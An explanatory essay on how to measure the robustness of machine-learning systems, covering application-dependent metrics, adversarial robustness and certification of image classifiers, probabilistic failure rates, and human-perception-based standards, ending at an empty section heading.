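# Measuring the robustness of machine-learning systems when the right measure depends on the application

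## What a robustness metric must specify, and why that is hard

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a trained model, or of a larger system built around one, to keep its performance acceptable when inputs or conditions change in specified ways. Good test results do not guarantee it. During development, one model matched certified ophthalmologists at grading photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) recounts this case and another in which a coloured patch placed in the scene disabled part of the vision software of self-driving cars. A robustness metric is a number that expresses how well performance holds under such changes. Much of the work of choosing one is deciding which changes count and how much loss of performance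 the application can tolerate, and these decisions have little to do with mathematics.

Suppose a car warns its driver of objects behind it. A camera records the scene, a program crops and rescales each image, a trained model marks the obstacles it recognises, a chime sounds, and the driver brakes. The model and the image-processing program together form the component. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a component as the trained model plus the data pipeline that feeds it. The system is everything that acts in the world, here the camera, the component, the chime, the brakes and the driver. A perturbation is a change to the component's input. Fog causes one, and so does a sticker designed to hide a bollard from the model. The share of obstacles that the component still finds in fog is a robustness metric. An acceptance criterion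 is the value of the metric that counts as good enough, such as "at least 95%".

The buyer wants a car that does not back into people, which is a system-level requirement. The 95% is a component-level requirement that somebody hopes will secure it, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. If the model misses a child in ten scattered images out of a few hundred, the chime still sounds in time, but if it misses the child in ten consecutive images just as the car starts to move, the chime may not, even though the metric is the same. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, note that robustness failures can arise from interactions among components and not only from the model. The people who train the model often never see the system's requirements, because they work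 in a separate team or for a contractor. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test, accuracy and related measures made up about 19% of the answers, roughly three times the share of anything else.

### The choices inside a metric

Defining a model as robust when small changes in its input cause small changes in its output is intuitive but too abstract to test, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how EU law treats robustness. The definition doesn't specify what counts as small or which output matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition, keeping up performance "under a variety of circumstances", also doesn't specify which circumstances are relevant, as Stanford researchers note in a post for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

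Tamponi and colleagues distinguish "robustness of what", the performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the perturbations it must withstand. For the reversing car, the performance could be the share of obstacles found, the error in their estimated distance, or the delay before the chime. In fog, a detector might keep one of these stable while another gets much worse.

The distinction builds on the four-part analysis by Freiesleben and Grote. In everyday speech, they observe, people call a coffee machine robust and leave it at that. Their replacement is a relation among a target (the thing that should stay stable), a modifier (the thing that changes), a domain (the changes to the modifier that count) and a tolerance (the most that the target may move). In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

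d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here do(M = m) means setting the modifier to m, as an experimenter would, and d measures how far the target then moves from its usual value. For example, let T be the share of obstacles found, M the weather, D every fog with a visibility above 50 metres, and α three percentage points. A detector that finds 98% of obstacles in clear air must find at least 95% in any such fog.

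Because d is a distance, a large improvement breaks the formula's condition just as a large loss does. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024), which adapts the definition for engineers, counts only degradation. A detector that finds 40% of obstacles in every kind of weather satisfies the formula perfectly. Stability is useful only if performance is decent to begin with, so both papers treat good performance under ordinary conditions as a precondition of robustness.

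The same problem affects the simplest score that Ben Braiek and Khomh list, accuracy on perturbed data divided by accuracy on clean data. Suppose one detector finds 60% of obstacles in clear air and 57% in fog, and another finds 95% and 80%. The first scores 0.95 and the second 0.84, although the second finds far more obstacles in fog. Other scores use other models as the baseline. The mean corruption error compares a model's error rate on corrupted images with that of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy predicted by the trend across many other models. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret any of these scores.

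The changes that belong in the domain depend on who might cause them and where the system is used. In Freiesleben and Grote's example, defence against deliberate attack may be crucial for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. A hospital that plans to buy new X-ray machines needs to know whether its model will still work on the images they produce.

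How often each change occurs also matters. If a detector finds 99% of obstacles in clear air and 80% in fog, it finds 98.8% overall in a town where one hour in a hundred is foggy, and about 94% where one hour in four is. The detector is the same in both towns, but the operating conditions (the situations the system will meet and their frequencies) differ.

An average of this kind doesn't show the hours when the system performs badly, and in some uses those hours matter too much to ignore. Worst-case robustness is performance under the most damaging perturbation in an allowed set. It suits settings where an attacker chooses the perturbation or where a single failure would be unacceptable. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the output stays correct when the perturbation is drawn at random from a stated distribution. Freiesleben and Grote's formula is a worst-case condition over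 the domain because it must hold "for every m". That is probably too strict for weather, since a detector would fail the condition because of one freak fog bank even if it handled all the others.

The last thing to specify is the tolerated loss, α. Freiesleben and Grote want a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Few would disagree, but the value of α can't be derived mathematically. A testable claim therefore has to name, in Owotogbe and colleagues' terms, the thing under assessment, the behaviour with its acceptance criterion, and the conditions. In their example, an image classifier must keep a specified minimum accuracy under Gaussian noise (random speckle) of a stated severity. Passing that test gives no evidence about how the classifier performs under blur or fog, which need separate tests.

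### Why a learned component resists measurement

Conventional software usually comes with a specification that a tester can check the program against. Developers turn to machine learning largely where they cannot write one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, railway and car industries, shows how hard it is to define "pedestrian" when specifying a pedestrian detector. The dictionary's "person going on foot" leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them, but the dictionary defines it using "human", which needs its own definition, and so on without end. Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It is a problem here because the detector receives only pixels, and the concept of a pedestrian is very far removed from them.

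So the training examples become part of the specification, and in some projects they are all of it. If the image collection contains no wheelchairs, a test set taken from it won't contain any either, and the detector can pass every test without anyone noticing the omission.

A tester also cannot try every possible input. The number of possible small colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 360,000 digits. Almost all of these images are meaningless static, but real-world data is still "virtually infinite", as Ben Braiek and Khomh put it, while every data set is finite. One practitioner in the survey by Lewis and colleagues spoke of a "potentially uncountable set of failures".

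Testers therefore sample, and a sample supports conclusions about the operating conditions only if it resembles them. Delseny and colleagues argue that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing the population's distribution. They fall back on documenting the sampling plan, sometimes asking an expert to judge whether it covers the intended domain of use, and restricting the model's use wherever that domain is not fully known. This is sensible engineering practice, but it makes the metric depend on someone's judgement of which conditions will occur in use.

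Even the size of a perturbation is hard to define. Some distances between two images are easy to compute, such as the largest change to any pixel, but they track changes in meaning poorly. Shifting a car's rear-camera image one pixel to the left changes thousands of pixel values, although the scene stays the same. Painting over a toddler at the far end of the driveway changes only a few values but also changes the correct answer.

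### Two detectors in the fog

Suppose a team has resolved these problems and agreed on a set of foggy images. On those images, detector A misses 10 objects and raises 50 false alarms, while detector B misses 2 and raises 200. Which detector is more robust to fog?

If a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, A is better, with a total harm of 60 against 202. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, B is better, because A's total is 10 × 100 + 50 = 1,050 and B's is 2 × 100 + 200 = 400. The order flips when a miss does 18.75 times as much harm as a false alarm, and further testing in fog cannot determine whether the true ratio is above or below that.

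A team that uses a standard score accepts a trade-off between types of error that it never discussed. Suppose detector A has a recall (the share of real objects found) of 90% and a precision (the share of alarms that were real) of 64%, while detector B has a recall of 98% and a precision of 33%. The F1 score, a common way to combine the two measures, treats misses and false alarms alike and is 0.75 for A and 0.49 for B. Tamponi and colleagues give two cases where equal weighting would be wrong. For a filter that selects harmless videos for children, precision matters more, since it is better to lose some good videos than to show a harmful one. The operator of a shoplifting detector may put recall first and tolerate false alerts, although a customer whom the guards stop by mistake might weigh the two errors differently.

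The harm an error does also depends on the rest of the system, so the same detector, tested on the same images, should get different scores in cars that use it differently. If the component in the reversing car only sounds a chime, a false alarm briefly irritates the driver, though the driver may eventually ignore the chime. If it operates the brakes, each false alarm jolts the car and may cause a collision with the car behind.

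### Five metrics and one score

All these choices would matter less if models that scored well on one robustness metric tended to score well on the others. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* on more than 500 image classifiers, of which 234 were public and 287 were trained by the team. They used three data sets whose test images differ from the training images in realistic ways. iWildCam contains pictures of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, with different cameras for training and testing. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, and its test images are from later years than its training images. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue in which the model must detect cancer, and its test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. The team computed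 five scores for each model, with higher scores being better.

| Property | How Corso and colleagues score it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | Share of correct answers on new images of the same kind as the training images |
| Robustness to shifted data | Accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on familiar data, averaged over two real shifts and one artificial corruption |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on familiar data, where an attack may change each pixel value by at most 3/255 of its range |
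| Calibration | 1 minus the average calibration error divided by 0.5 |
| Detection of foreign inputs | Chance that a foreign image gets a higher suspicion score than a familiar one, averaged over four detection methods |

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. The divisor 0.5 is the calibration error of a yes-or-no classifier that is always certain but right only half the time.

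To compare the scores, the team sorted the models into seven groups by training method, subtracted each group's average from its models' scores, and pooled the results. For each pair of scores, they then calculated R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relation with the other explains. Most values were below 0.2. The main exception was a positive link between calibration and robustness to shifted data, which appeared on all three data sets and seemed to come mostly from models the team had fine-tuned (trained further from an existing general-purpose model). Accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative link, and a few links appeared on only one data set.

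The subtraction removes the differences between training methods, some of which did raise several scores together. Combining the outputs of several models improved everything except the detection of foreign inputs, and fine-tuning brought large gains on all three data sets. But among models trained in similar ways, a high score on one property is poor evidence of a high score on another, which is a problem for anyone choosing between two such models. In a post for CSET, the team adds that properties nobody measures, such as performance in real use, might not improve along with the measured ones.

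*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a later study with fewer models but more qualities, rated 326 image classifiers on nine qualities and compared them all together, without removing the effect of training method. Most qualities rose and fell together, except calibration and model size. More accurate models tended to have higher adversarial robustness, whereas Corso and colleagues had found a weak link in the opposite direction. Differences in the data and in the treatment of training methods may each explain part of this disagreement. But the later study supports the earlier one on the point that matters most for choosing a metric, since it found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to corrupted images or to images from other domains, such as sketches. One training recipe raised the average adversarial score from 0.12 to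 0.47 but cut the average score on corrupted images from 0.50 to 0.06, a loss that an engineer who tested only against attacks would have missed.

The best evidence for a package comes from language models. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six data sets. They presented each question in 24 configurations that kept its meaning, using changes such as paraphrases and stray characters, and counted a model as robust on a question only if its answers agreed across all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency, and they suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. That seems plausible for harmless rewording of easy questions. But two of the models were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test,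 and gave consistent answers on 78% and 56% of the questions. The team also limits its conclusion to light changes like these and does not extend it to strong attacks.

Corso and colleagues average their five scores into one "holistic reliability" score, with equal weights, and acknowledge that the average loses detail. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 0.9 on four properties and 0.1 under attack averages 0.74, the same as one that scores 0.74 on all five. The first model is the better choice for sorting wildlife photographs, where nobody is attacking the system, but the second is better for a filter whose targets are trying to get past it.

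In the study, fine-tuning raised the combined score less on the cancer images than on the other two tasks, mainly because the fine-tuned models did badly under attack. Yet the post for CSET describes such attacks as typically less relevant to medical imaging, so a hospital that ranked models by the combined score would mark some of them down for a weakness that may matter little to it. The team also averaged within individual scores, combining results from three shifts because they wanted high scorers to do well on all three. The lowest of the three results would serve that aim better, since an average lets a strong result on one shift offset a weak one on another.

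Hesse and colleagues let users adjust the weights in their combined score. By default, the three kinds of robustness together count as much as accuracy, which is a defensible choice but not the only possible one. The five models with the highest combined scores differ strongly across qualities, and the top-ranked model trails others in the top five on adversarial robustness and calibration.

Corso and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds for these numbers, because acceptable values depend on the use. Aviation can require failure rates as low as one per billion hours, while some medical settings tolerate far higher rates when the alternative is also risky. They propose that researchers design whole systems for realistic problems, with a learned model as one part, and work out from the design what the model must achieve. Thresholds could also be based on the performance of people who already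 do the job.

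## Image classifiers under small pixel changes

The adversarial score in Corso and colleagues' average is a version of the robustness metric researchers use most. The metric grew out of the discovery, more than a decade ago, that a change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Classifiers are still far less robust to such changes than human vision is, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

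### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under every change of size at most ε. For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a classifier f,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

Here δ lists the amounts added to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ is its size, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a single harmful change makes an image's contribution 0. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and a harmful change exists for 30 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 60%.

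Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. In CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one of these numbers. Its usual limit is 8/255, so an attacker may change every number by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual limit is 0.5. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one number by 0.5 or every number by about 2.3/255. A third measure, ℓ0, is the number of pixels changed.

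For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. For MNIST, a collection of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, researchers have used limits as high as 0.3 and even 0.4 of the full range. These limits are conventions, based on the idea that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same.

### Attacks and certificates

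Nobody can try every allowed change to an image, so researchers estimate robust accuracy from above with attacks and from below with proofs.

An attack is a search for a small change that makes the classifier misclassify an image. The best-known method, projected gradient descent, starts from a small random change and calculates which way to move each pixel value to increase the classifier's error. It moves every value a short step in that direction, pulls back any value that goes beyond the limit, and repeats. A successful search proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but when a search fails, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

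The bound has often been loose. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, therefore runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. It also invites outsiders to design attacks against particular defences, so that it can show the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

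A certificate is a proof that no change within the limit alters the classifier's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound because a proof method can fail on an image where the classifier is robust.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates one kind of proof with a toy network that computes y = 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the maximum between 0 and 2, and therefore y between 0 and 2. This proves, without testing any inputs, that y is never negative. For a classifier, the same arithmetic can show that the correct class always outscores the others. However, the calculated ranges become looser with every layer, and in a deep network they soon become too wide to prove anything unless the network was trained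 for this kind of proof.

Another kind of proof uses a limit on how fast the output can change. If a yes-or-no classifier answers by the sign of a score s, and the score changes by at most K times the change in the input, then the answer stays the same for every input change smaller than |s|/K. With a score of 0.6 and K = 2, that covers every change smaller than 0.3.

Randomised smoothing works with any network, but what it certifies is a vote. The tester adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most frequent answer. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, gives the guaranteed ℓ2 radius as

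r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the vote, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Because the shares come from a sample, the guarantee holds only at a stated level of confidence.

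The two bounds can be close together or too far apart to be useful. Mao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network to make its robustness easier to prove. At the usual limit of 8/255, it had a certified accuracy of 35.34% and an accuracy under attack of 36.11%, so its robust accuracy lies between those figures. A second network, which they trained on attacked images, scored almost the same under attack, 35.93%. But the proof method failed on each of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and the team recorded a certified accuracy of about 0%. The second network may be as robust as the first, but the method could not prove it. The first network was less accurate on unaltered images, labelling 52.71% correctly, against 78.71% for the second.

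### Where the scores stand

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of all 186 defended models that RobustBench listed. These are the models with the highest AutoAttack scores:

| Images | Allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
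| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on this leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leading scores did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10, with a score of 73.71%, so a cautious estimate of the best result under the ℓ∞ limit is about 74 to 75%.

Defended models also make more mistakes on ordinary images, and none of the 186 models matched the best undefended classifier. The best undefended classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, and the most robust models score 5.9 and 12.2 percentage points lower.

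Certified scores are lower, and they are mostly for smaller changes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images under an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 (about 0.14), less than a third of the ℓ2 limit in the table. It certified 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). On ImageNet, it certified 41.2% at 36/255 and, with a separately trained model, 22.4% at a limit of 1.

### Why this metric became the standard

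According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the metric deliberately chose a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Scoring is easy because each altered image keeps the label of the original, so researchers don't have to pay people to look at millions of new images. Two laboratories that use the same limit and the same attack can also compare their results directly. Well over fifty of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed followed the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε. According to RobustBench, there are now more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness.

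The solution has mostly failed to carry over, despite hopes that it would. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best defences under these rules came from training on the metric itself, and that their benefits don't seem to extend to other kinds of attack. Consistent with this, Hesse and colleagues more recently found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to corrupted images.

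### Real attackers and tiny changes

Many of the defence papers presented their work as a contribution to security. Gilmer and colleagues examined this claim by looking for a real system whose attacker would have to make changes nobody could notice, but they did not find a convincing example.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message or draw the image from scratch. In the most popular example in the literature, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could get the same result by knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works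 even in the rain. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so a car's designers need to handle missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

The paper also reports a small experiment on the best MNIST defence of the time, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background around each digit, the digit remained perfectly legible, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random position and angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries.

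An even simpler attack is to submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. The defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered images. According to the figures in Bunzel's paper, the most robust model misclassifies about 21% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 9% for the best undefended model.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection. In his view, the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and small-change attacks find errors very reliably. He proposed choosing between models by estimating how often attacks will occur. In the example he cites, a defended model is the better choice when attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs.

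The same calculation applies to the current best models. Suppose the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of ordinary images right and 0% of attacked ones, while the most robust model gets 93.6% and 75.28%. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall if attacks exceed 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3% of inputs. For ImageNet, the break-even point is about 16%. Few image classifiers face that many attacks, although a filter for banned content might. The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within the limit on pixel changes, which Gilmer and colleagues doubt.

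RobustBench defends the metric mainly by citing work in other areas, where robustness to small changes helped adapt models to new tasks, explain their decisions and handle unfamiliar perturbations. Goodfellow also calls the study of small changes useful basic research. These are good reasons to keep studying small changes, but they don't make a high score evidence that a product is secure. A low score is more informative, since an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones.

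### When the right answer changes

Gilmer and colleagues object that the allowed changes are too small. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that some are also too large. Within the usual limits for MNIST, they could change an image so that people saw a different digit while a "robust" model still classified it as the original one.

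The researchers' program took an image of a digit and searched the training images for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then changed the first image to look as much like the second as the limit on pixel changes permitted. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

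The team tested these images on a model with 87% certified accuracy at that limit. On the program's 100 images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human readers only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with the readers 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof correctly guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, but for many of these images the answer should have changed.

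An undefended model agreed with people more often than any defended model tested, and training against larger changes reduced agreement further. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

A better choice of ε would not fully solve the problem. For each image there is some smallest change that makes people see a different digit. If ε is larger than that change, a perfectly robust model must get the changed image wrong. If ε is smaller, the model may still fail on larger harmless changes, such as a slight shift of the whole picture. Avoiding both failures would require a measure of distance that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But anyone with such a measure could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour,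 so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the right distance is as hard as solving the original task.

MNIST may be a special case, because a limit of 0.4 is nearly 13 times as large as 8/255, and at 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they predicted that the problem would appear in other collections as defences improved.

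Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the model that scored 73.71% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they examined the 2,629 images it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, relabelled them. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly matched their original labels. Some had become a blur, but in 39% of the 727, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the model, for instance when a horse had come to look like another animal.

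Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90% on the full set of attacked images, and they predict that models with unlimited computing power would level off at about the same score. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. They propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their model's score to 79.49%. This seems right in principle, although three labellers from the team that built the model are a weak basis for a new benchmark. The metric also loses some of its appeal because a person now has to check the images.

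### From the worst case to a failure rate

If one in 10,000 noisy versions of an image fools a classifier, that image counts as a complete failure under robust accuracy. Its probabilistic robustness is 99.99%, which is more useful to an engineer who expects sensor noise but no attacker.

For a single input x, Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines probabilistic robustness as

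PR(x, γ) = P(f(x′) = f(x)),

where x′ is a random variation of x, drawn from a stated distribution within a distance γ. This definition compares the classifier with itself, so a classifier that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, compare its answers with the correct label instead, which is what a failure rate requires.

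The simplest way to estimate the probability of failure is to draw random variations and count the failures. If 3,000 draws produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below about 0.01% takes 30,000 draws without a failure. For very rare failures, statisticians use sampling methods that approach the failures in stages. As of 2025, Zhao knew of no standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness.

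A result for one image, or for one kind of image, says little about a product. Dong and colleagues connect the two by means of the operational profile, a term from software engineering for how often each kind of input occurs in use. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight it by the region's share of use:

expected failure rate = Σ (share of use × failure rate), summed over all regions.

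If the obstacle detector in a reversing car failed on 0.1% of images in clear weather, 1% in rain and 20% in fog, it would probably fail more often at a foggy harbour than in an inland town.

| Region | Failure rate | Share of use, inland | Contribution | Share of use, harbour | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Rain | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.30% |
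| Fog | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 20% | 4.00% |
| Total | | | 0.38% | | 4.35% |

The detector fails more than 11 times as often at the harbour as inland. Even inland, fog causes more than half of the failures, so halving the failure rate in fog would reduce the total failure rate slightly more (to 0.28%) than eliminating every failure in clear weather (to 0.29%).

The calculation assumes that the three regions cover everything the detector will encounter, that the test images in each region resemble the ones it will receive there, and that the shares of use are accurate. If fog turns out to make up 2% of inland use and clear weather 89%, the total failure rate rises from 0.38% to 0.58%, so an error of one percentage point in a weather forecast increases failures by about half.

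This calculation doesn't work when there is an attacker, because the shares of use describe inputs that nobody chose. Someone who wants the detector to fail will wait for fog or imitate it, so the relevant failure rate is 20%. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can also choose the exact image needs to find only one that works and can then use it every time. To measure robustness against that attacker, the tester has to go back to the worst case over all the changes the attacker could really make, including ones far larger than 8/255.

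## Recognising cars as well as people can

Frost or glare can change a photograph by far more than 8/255 per pixel, yet a driver who glances at it can still recognise the car. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base a standard on this observation in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*: if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's. They reason that a component that takes over a task from people should at least cope with the changes that people cope with. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, people's performance determines the domain, so engineers do not have to choose a limit by convention.

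To make the standard testable, the team needed a way to measure how much an image has changed and an experiment to find how much change causes people to start making mistakes.

### A scale for visible change

The settings of an image-editing program make a poor scale. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while the same adjustment to a bright photograph can wash it out. Hu and colleagues therefore score the resulting image, using two existing measures of image quality. The visual signal-to-noise ratio, VSNR, is infinite when people cannot see any difference between the original and the altered version. Visual information fidelity, VIF, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy and above 1 if the alteration improved the picture. For an original x and an altered version x′, the visual change is

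Δv(x, x′) = 0, if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1;

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise.

A score of 0 means no visible harm, and a score near 1 means almost none of the original's information is left. In the paper's examples, one photograph of a car scores 0.507 when brightened and 0.985 when defocused. The score suits noise, blur and changes in colour or brightness, but not geometric changes such as rotation.

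The team chose its image changes using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. Of the 50 changes in two software collections, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. The team tested eight, each matching a different hazard: shifts in the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

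### Two requirements

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is about right answers. Within the range of changes that leaves people's accuracy intact, the component must be at least as accurate as it is on the original images:

accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c ≥ accuracy on originals.

The second, prediction-preservation, is about giving the same answer before and after the change, whether or not it is right:

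share of answers kept when Δv ≤ t_p ≥ share of answers kept when Δv ≤ ε.

Here t_c and t_p are the limits of the human-tolerated range for correct answers and for unchanged answers, respectively, and ε is a very small visual change. The comparison uses barely altered images because a component always agrees with itself on identical ones, which would set an unfair target of 100%. The second requirement doesn't need labelled images, so engineers can check it on pictures collected in use.

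The paper illustrates both requirements with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and three photographs, each brightened to two different degrees. ResNet50 classified one of the three originals and two of the six brightened versions correctly. Both shares are 33%, so it met the first requirement even though it was wrong two times out of three. It kept its answer on all three lightly brightened versions but on only five of the six versions overall, so it failed the second.

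### The range people tolerate

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight changes, the team prepared 1,000 pairs of an original and an altered image and collected five people's answers to every image. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The team tested the originals too because their official labels came from people who had unlimited time to look.

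The team then sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results into a curve and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals (or, for unchanged answers, than on barely altered images). These are the limits for ImageNet photographs and, for four of the changes, the tiny CIFAR-10 images:

| Change | ImageNet, correct answers (t_c) | ImageNet, same answers (t_p) | CIFAR-10, correct answers (t_c) | CIFAR-10, same answers (t_p) |
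|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's running text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

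Many of these limits are very high. People could still recognise cars in defocused photographs that had lost nearly all of their original information, as measured by VIF. The limits also range from 0.28 to 0.98 across the kinds of change, so Δv is not quite the common scale it was meant to be. Equal scores don't mean equal difficulty for people, so each kind of change needs its own experiment to find its limit.

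A limit also depends on how many people took part, because it marks the point where the researchers could detect a drop, and a small drop is harder to tell from chance in a small sample. An experiment with fewer participants would therefore tend to find a wider tolerated range, making the test harder for the machine. Hu and colleagues did check whether the limits depend on particular pictures, and found that two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, gave curves statistically indistinguishable from the full set's.

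### Thirteen models and a strict test

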